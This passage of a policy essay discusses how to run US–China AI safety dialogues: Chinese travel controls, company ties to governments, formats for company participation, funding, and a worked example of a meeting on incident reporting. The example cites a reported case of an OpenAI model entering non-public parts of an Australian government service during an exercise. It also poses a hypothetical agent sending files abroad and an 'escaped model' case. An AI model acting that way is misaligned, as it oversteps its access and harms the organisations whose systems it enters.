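The regulation does not explain the approvals that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that it creates no general system of exit approval and that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving merely because of her job or employer. They distinguish an employer's internal travel approval from a legal exit ban. The approval system for AI staff seems to have some other basis, which the government has not published. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that outsiders would learn how China applies the new rules only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

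The new rules could affect what participants say as well as whether they come. Song and Guan advise companies to check before a trip whether oral communication could transfer controlled technology. An engineer who revealed too much technical detail at one dialogue might be unable to travel to the next. Hosts who write invitation letters are responsible for their accuracy. A host who described a US–China AI dialogue as a general academic conference to make approval easier could get the guest into trouble.

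Travel controls also change who attends. The authorities are most likely to keep home the people who do the most advanced work, and those people know the most about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards. Policy specialists and junior researchers may find it easier to go. If someone on the restricted list attends a dialogue in Geneva, an official probably approved the trip, perhaps because the meeting seemed useful or simply harmless. The approval doesn't show that anyone gave the attendee instructions.

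Chinese staff could attend a meeting in Shanghai without facing the exit controls, but American staff might hesitate to go. Chong mentioned Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan province in June 2026. The US government called the detention improper, while China said Min Zin was suspected of breaking its laws.

### American companies and their own government

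A Chinese participant could fairly ask whom the Americans represent. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. A month earlier, OpenAI's product chief and Meta's chief technology officer became lieutenant colonels in the US Army Reserve. OpenAI's board has included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. If a Chinese company had links like these, many Americans would regard its employees as representatives of the state.

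On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety promises. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An OpenAI employee who describes her company's new auditor at a dialogue is therefore also describing a promise the company made to the president. A Chinese listener might mistake this for American policy, although the accord is voluntary and she does not speak for the government.

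American companies can resist their government more openly than Chinese companies can. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic took the government to court. No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have challenged its government in this way. But Anthropic's independence has limits too, since it obeyed the Commerce Department's June order on foreign access to its models.

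American security agencies can also seek help. With a national security letter, the FBI can demand certain customer records from a communications company without a judge's approval, and it usually forbids the company to reveal the demand. The company can challenge the letter in court, and the FBI cannot use one to find out what an employee heard at a meeting. The CIA has long asked American scientists and businesspeople what they learned abroad, but those asked are free to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law gives employees no comparable right.

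American employees with a security clearance must also tell their government about private foreign trips before they travel, and must report continuing close contacts with foreigners. An organiser who asks Chinese guests whether an official knows about their trip should ask the Americans the same question.

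## How can organisers gain company expertise and limit its drawbacks?

Organisers can draw on company knowledge without having company staff attend the whole meeting. They can invite staff for an hour, meet them after the independent experts have finished, or put questions to former employees. These options differ mainly in when company employees speak and who hears them.

| Arrangement | Knowledge it brings | Problem it reduces | Main cost |
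|---|---|---|---|
| Full participation | Current experience, whenever a question comes up | Unworkable proposals | Every legal and commercial risk |
| Briefing at one session | Cleared material and some answers | Company influence on the conclusions | Nobody from a company checks later drafts |
| Meeting executives after experts agree a text | Whether companies would accept it | Company influence on the wording | Corrections come late |
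| Academics with a part-time company post | Some inside knowledge | Dependence on one employer | Divided loyalties and the same secrecy duties |
| Former employees | How a company really works | Pressure from a current employer | Ageing knowledge |
| Intermediary between the two sides | Each side's answers to the other's questions | Direct contact between rivals | Delay and errors in retelling |
| Companies alone | Detailed comparison of methods | Disclosure to outsiders | Severe competition-law risk and no independent check |

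### Full seats and single sessions

Full participation by company staff is most useful when a group is drafting rules that companies would have to carry out, because any redraft can introduce a mistake. The largest example is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its ten contributors from large Western and Chinese technology firms were among more than 100 people, too few to dominate, but the same ten would make up half of a twenty-person meeting.

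A company might send an engineer to give a single ninety-minute briefing, in which she presents material her employer has cleared and takes questions. After she leaves, the other participants can say openly if they don't believe her. The organiser can also schedule rival companies at different times so that their employees don't hear each other. Parliamentary committees take evidence in much the same way, though no US–China AI dialogue has publicly reported doing so.

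A prepared briefing tends to add little to what the company has already published. Employees contribute most when they react to a specific proposal, which the group won't have on the first morning. The organiser would do better to schedule the briefing after the group has roughly drafted a proposal, even a bad one.

### Executives after the experts

IDAIS has twice held its main meeting with executives after the experts had agreed on their statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day discussing research and possible regulation, and ended the day with a statement on red lines. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists again completed their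 technical discussions before presenting their statement to officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies, according to IDAIS.

Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, gives a reason not to let companies write such texts. He argues that investment and national security concerns have put "the most ambitious and least cautious" in charge of AI development, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have a chance of correcting this. Gardels has a stake in the series because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. Still, an executive who helped write the Beijing red lines might well have softened them.

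The separation was incomplete, since a few company employees signed these two statements and the Venice one that Gardels praised. In practice, IDAIS let in a few technically minded company people and kept the wider group of executives from negotiating the text.

The published accounts record that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but not what the executives thought. Any executive who noticed a clause her company could not carry out did so only after the experts had agreed to it. Organisers could fix this by showing executives an unfinished draft, asking them only for factual objections, and letting the independent experts decide which to accept. This adds at least half a day to the meeting, and some executives will probably lobby anyway.

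### People with one foot outside

Some IDAIS signatories, such as Sam Bowman and Tang Jie, held both company and university posts when they signed. Such people can explain a company's constraints in terms other academics trust, and they have a career outside the company if they displease it. But they are still bound by their employment contracts, so organisers should treat them as company staff when checking confidentiality, competition law and the Entity List, even if the programme lists them as academics.

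Former employees no longer need a manager's permission to attend, but they are still bound by confidentiality and many keep shares. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Zhang Ya-Qin knows how a large Chinese technology company makes decisions, but he left Baidu in 2019, before anyone had to contain a swarm of AI agents. Someone who left recently is more up to date, but may have left in anger or hope to return, so the organiser should ask about both.

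### Go-betweens and company-only talks

An intermediary can put the same written questions to companies in both countries and give each side a summary of the other's answers. Chinese engineers who can't get permission to travel could still contribute. Concordia AI already does something similar less formally, as when it briefed OpenAI staff in October 2026. However, the method is slow because every follow-up question needs another round, and the summaries lose nuance. Each side also has to trust the intermediary to pass on only what that side agreed to share. Companies would probably trust a Beijing organisation more if it worked with an American or Singaporean partner, since each partner could check the other's summary. Competition law still applies to the questions and the summaries.

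A dialogue for companies alone could go deepest into methods, since everyone present would understand the details. But companies can fail to agree even in favourable conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published what they found. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that early in 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models but did not, although both are American and anyone in America can buy the products involved. Anthropic and Moonshot AI, by contrast, would start from accusations of theft. There is no public record of a US–China safety dialogue for companies alone, and outsiders would have good reason to distrust the conclusions of one.

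### The 2023 guide for organisers

The most detailed advice on running these meetings is the guide that Guest and colleagues wrote for IAPS. It is dated 31 October 2023, the day of the first IDAIS meeting, so they had almost no AI safety dialogues to learn from. They relied instead on similar past events, handbooks on Track II diplomacy, and their own experience of AI governance.

The guide acknowledges the limits of its evidence. One of the past events it draws on is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The conference clearly reduced the risks of a new technology, but 127 of its 139 participants came from institutions in the United States or allied countries. The handbooks it uses mostly deal with violent conflicts, often inside a single country. The guide also says that its writers had limited experience of safety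 dialogues in particular.

No trial has compared dialogues that follow the guide with dialogues that don't, so its advice is informed judgement by analogy. IDAIS has since adopted several of the same practices, but this is not independent support, because Fynn Heide, who wrote the guide with two others, co-founded the organisation that runs IDAIS.

The guide suggests that organisers consider leaving out researchers who directly advance the most capable models, unless a particular dialogue really needs them. It also warns against exaggerating the danger of leaks, because researchers who want to spread an idea can publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think it dangerous will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. This is a good response to fears of deliberate sharing but a weaker one to fears of accidental disclosure, since conference speakers prepare their slides in advance,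 while dialogue participants have to answer unexpected questions in informal conversation.

### Rules that support every arrangement

Organisers should establish personal capacity in the invitation, which could read: "We invite you in a personal capacity. Nothing you say commits your employer or government, and you may take part without signing anything." It should also ask the guest to tell her employer about the meeting, because a company that discovers it later may forbid her to attend the next one.

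Before the meeting, every participant should declare their employer, shares, consulting work and research grants, as members of the ozone panels do. This includes professors, some of whom are reluctant to say how much they depend on company money. The organiser can share the declarations with participants without publishing them. Guest and colleagues want the chair to be equally open, since participants who discover a hidden motive halfway through will stop trusting the chair.

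The host's funding also matters. The Safe AI Forum began as a project of the non-profit FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It accepts no funding from corporate AI laboratories. Foundations can provide at least some of the money instead. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for IDAIS of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum's policy applies only to funding, so an Anthropic researcher, for example, could still attend.

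Guest and colleagues recommend funders with no strong party loyalty and no reputation for being hard or soft on the other country. They cite Cyrus Eaton, who gave the Pugwash conferences much of their early money. Many Americans thought he favoured communism, which damaged the conferences' credibility in the United States.

Company money can also reach safety work through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum has a research fund with several philanthropic backers, and the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names Meridian Prime as the fund's independent administrator. That arrangement may be good enough for research grants, where other scientists can check the results. A closed meeting produces little that outsiders can check, so the stricter policy suits it better. Companies could reasonably pay for their own employees' flights and nothing else.

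A lawyer should clear the agenda before the invitations go out, for the competition-law reasons already discussed. Organisers can also leave out disputes that the meeting cannot settle. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the official talks of September 2026 left out chip export controls. An unofficial group working on incidents could do the same if the Chinese participants agree and don't see the omission as an American trick to avoid the subject.

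Organisers need someone to enforce limits on technical detail. They can start from Guest and Williams's sorting of topics, but a chair with a diplomatic background may not notice when an answer about testing turns into instructions. A technically trained co-chair could notice and interrupt. Interpreters also need some knowledge of machine learning, or they may translate a careful refusal to answer as a hint.

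Participants should also have a real choice about signing a joint statement. If the organiser announces twenty guests and publishes nineteen signatures, readers can tell that someone declined, which puts pressure on everyone to sign. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only the participants who benefit from publicity, and saying openly that others attended. Even when people sign as individuals, their signatures tend to be linked to their companies. Tang Jie signed a public appeal for limits on AI as an individual, but the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* gives his title as founder of Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. A summary without names avoids this but has somewhat less authority. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate.

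Records can undo some of this protection. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes small-group sessions on AI incidents held under the Chatham House Rule. Staff then transcribed, anonymised and analysed the discussions. This is an efficient way for a group of academics to keep everything useful. When company staff are present, a page of agreed conclusions is safer than a transcript, because even an anonymised remark about a company's night shift may identify the only engineer who could have made it, and a court could demand the transcript.

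### An example: twenty people and two days on AI incidents

Suppose a university in Singapore hosts a two-day meeting in early 2027 to draft two pages on which AI incidents the United States and China should report to each other, how soon, and through whom. The two governments have agreed on a channel but have not published these details. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A phone line alone would not prevent that. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

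Organisers can have everyone read the same published cases beforehand, such as the Hugging Face break-in and an incident involving an OpenAI model in June 2026. During an internal exercise, the model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The Australian case is the more awkward of the two because it involved an American model, a third country's computers and no known victim, which leaves open whether Beijing should be told about it.

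The organiser could fill the twenty places in three ways, each with eight Americans, eight Chinese and four people from other countries. Those four are hard to choose because, as Guest and colleagues found, all but three of the ten leading producers of AI research were clear American allies, the exceptions being the United States, China and India.

| Participants | Independent experts only | Company staff at set sessions | Full participation |
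|---|---|---|---|
| Former officials and diplomats | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Academics and think-tank researchers | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluators and cybersecurity responders | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Former company employees | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Current company staff | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A group made up only of independent experts could agree on categories of incident, a form for the first notice and definitions of the key words in both languages. It would probably decide that an escaped model entering a foreign system should be reported through the channel, even if no one was hurt. It would struggle to agree on numbers, because the two former employees could only guess how quickly a company confirms a break-in, and their guesses might be a year out of date. The group would be wise to leave the deadline blank. The meeting would be cheap and quick to arrange, with hardly any competition-law risk.

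Organisers can bring in company staff for set sessions. The sixteen independent participants write a rough draft on the first morning. That afternoon, two employees of American companies and two of Chinese companies come in one at a time and apply the draft to an invented incident, in which an alarm at two in the morning shows a test agent sending files to a hospital's server abroad. Each employee explains whom the engineer on duty would wake, when the company would know enough to tell its government, and whether it would have missed the draft's deadline by then.

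The sixteen participants would revise the text that evening. The four company visitors would return separately the next morning to point out factual mistakes, then leave before the final discussion. The resulting text could include a deadline that companies in both countries might meet, without the companies having voted on it. The organiser would need a couple of months to get the visitors' material cleared. Some of the visitors may dislike being treated as witnesses, and all four would get to know hardly anyone.

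Under **full participation**, three employees of American companies and three of Chinese companies stay for both days. They could discuss the practical details most fully, such as what a first notice can safely leave out. If the group got stuck, the organiser could ask one engineer from each country to draft the form with an evaluator. Guest and colleagues recommend small working groups for this purpose, and cite a suggestion that Indian and Pakistani submariners might break a deadlock in a wider group because they share an unusual job. The evaluator matters because two engineers alone are also the most likely pair to drift into details that neither is allowed to share.

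Only full participation gives company staff time to form working relationships. An engineer in Hangzhou who receives a puzzling alert may read it more calmly if she has met somebody from the company that caused it. But six of the twenty participants would work for companies that benefit from a narrow definition of "incident". They would also need a lawyer in the room for two days, and the presence of a researcher from a firm on the Entity List would restrict what the Americans could say. Full participation makes most sense for a series that invites the same people back, because relationships take more than one meeting to develop and lapse when people change jobs.

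The set sessions look best for this task. The group needs facts from the companies when it has a rough draft and again when the draft is nearly final, and it gains less from company staff in between. If the governments wanted only shared definitions, the independent experts would be enough.

### When American companies accept and Chinese companies decline

This outcome is quite likely, given the travel limits and the refusals of July 2026. If the organiser had planned for full participation and went ahead anyway, three Americans would explain what is practical, and nobody could say whether it would work in China. The draft would suit companies that run closed models on their own computers. The Chinese participants might also suspect, as some already do, that the safety rules were American rules presented as Singaporean ones.

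The organiser should first find out why the companies declined. An engineer who cannot leave China might join one session by video, with everyone assuming that it is being recorded. A company that doesn't want to attend alongside Anthropic might answer written questions through Concordia AI. If the companies object to the subject, neither option will help, and the organiser shouldn't press an individual engineer to come without her employer's consent.

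Meanwhile, she can move the American staff to the set sessions and ask them to use only published material, which the Chinese participants can take home and check. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and this would be one. She might fill the empty Chinese places with researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They are not a full replacement, because a research laboratory may have little experience of alarms from a commercial service with millions of users.

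If no Chinese company takes part, organisers should state this in the published summary and mark each clause that the group has checked only with American companies. For example, they would need to mark a duty to halt every copy of a model within an hour, because many Chinese models are open and their developers cannot halt copies that other people run.
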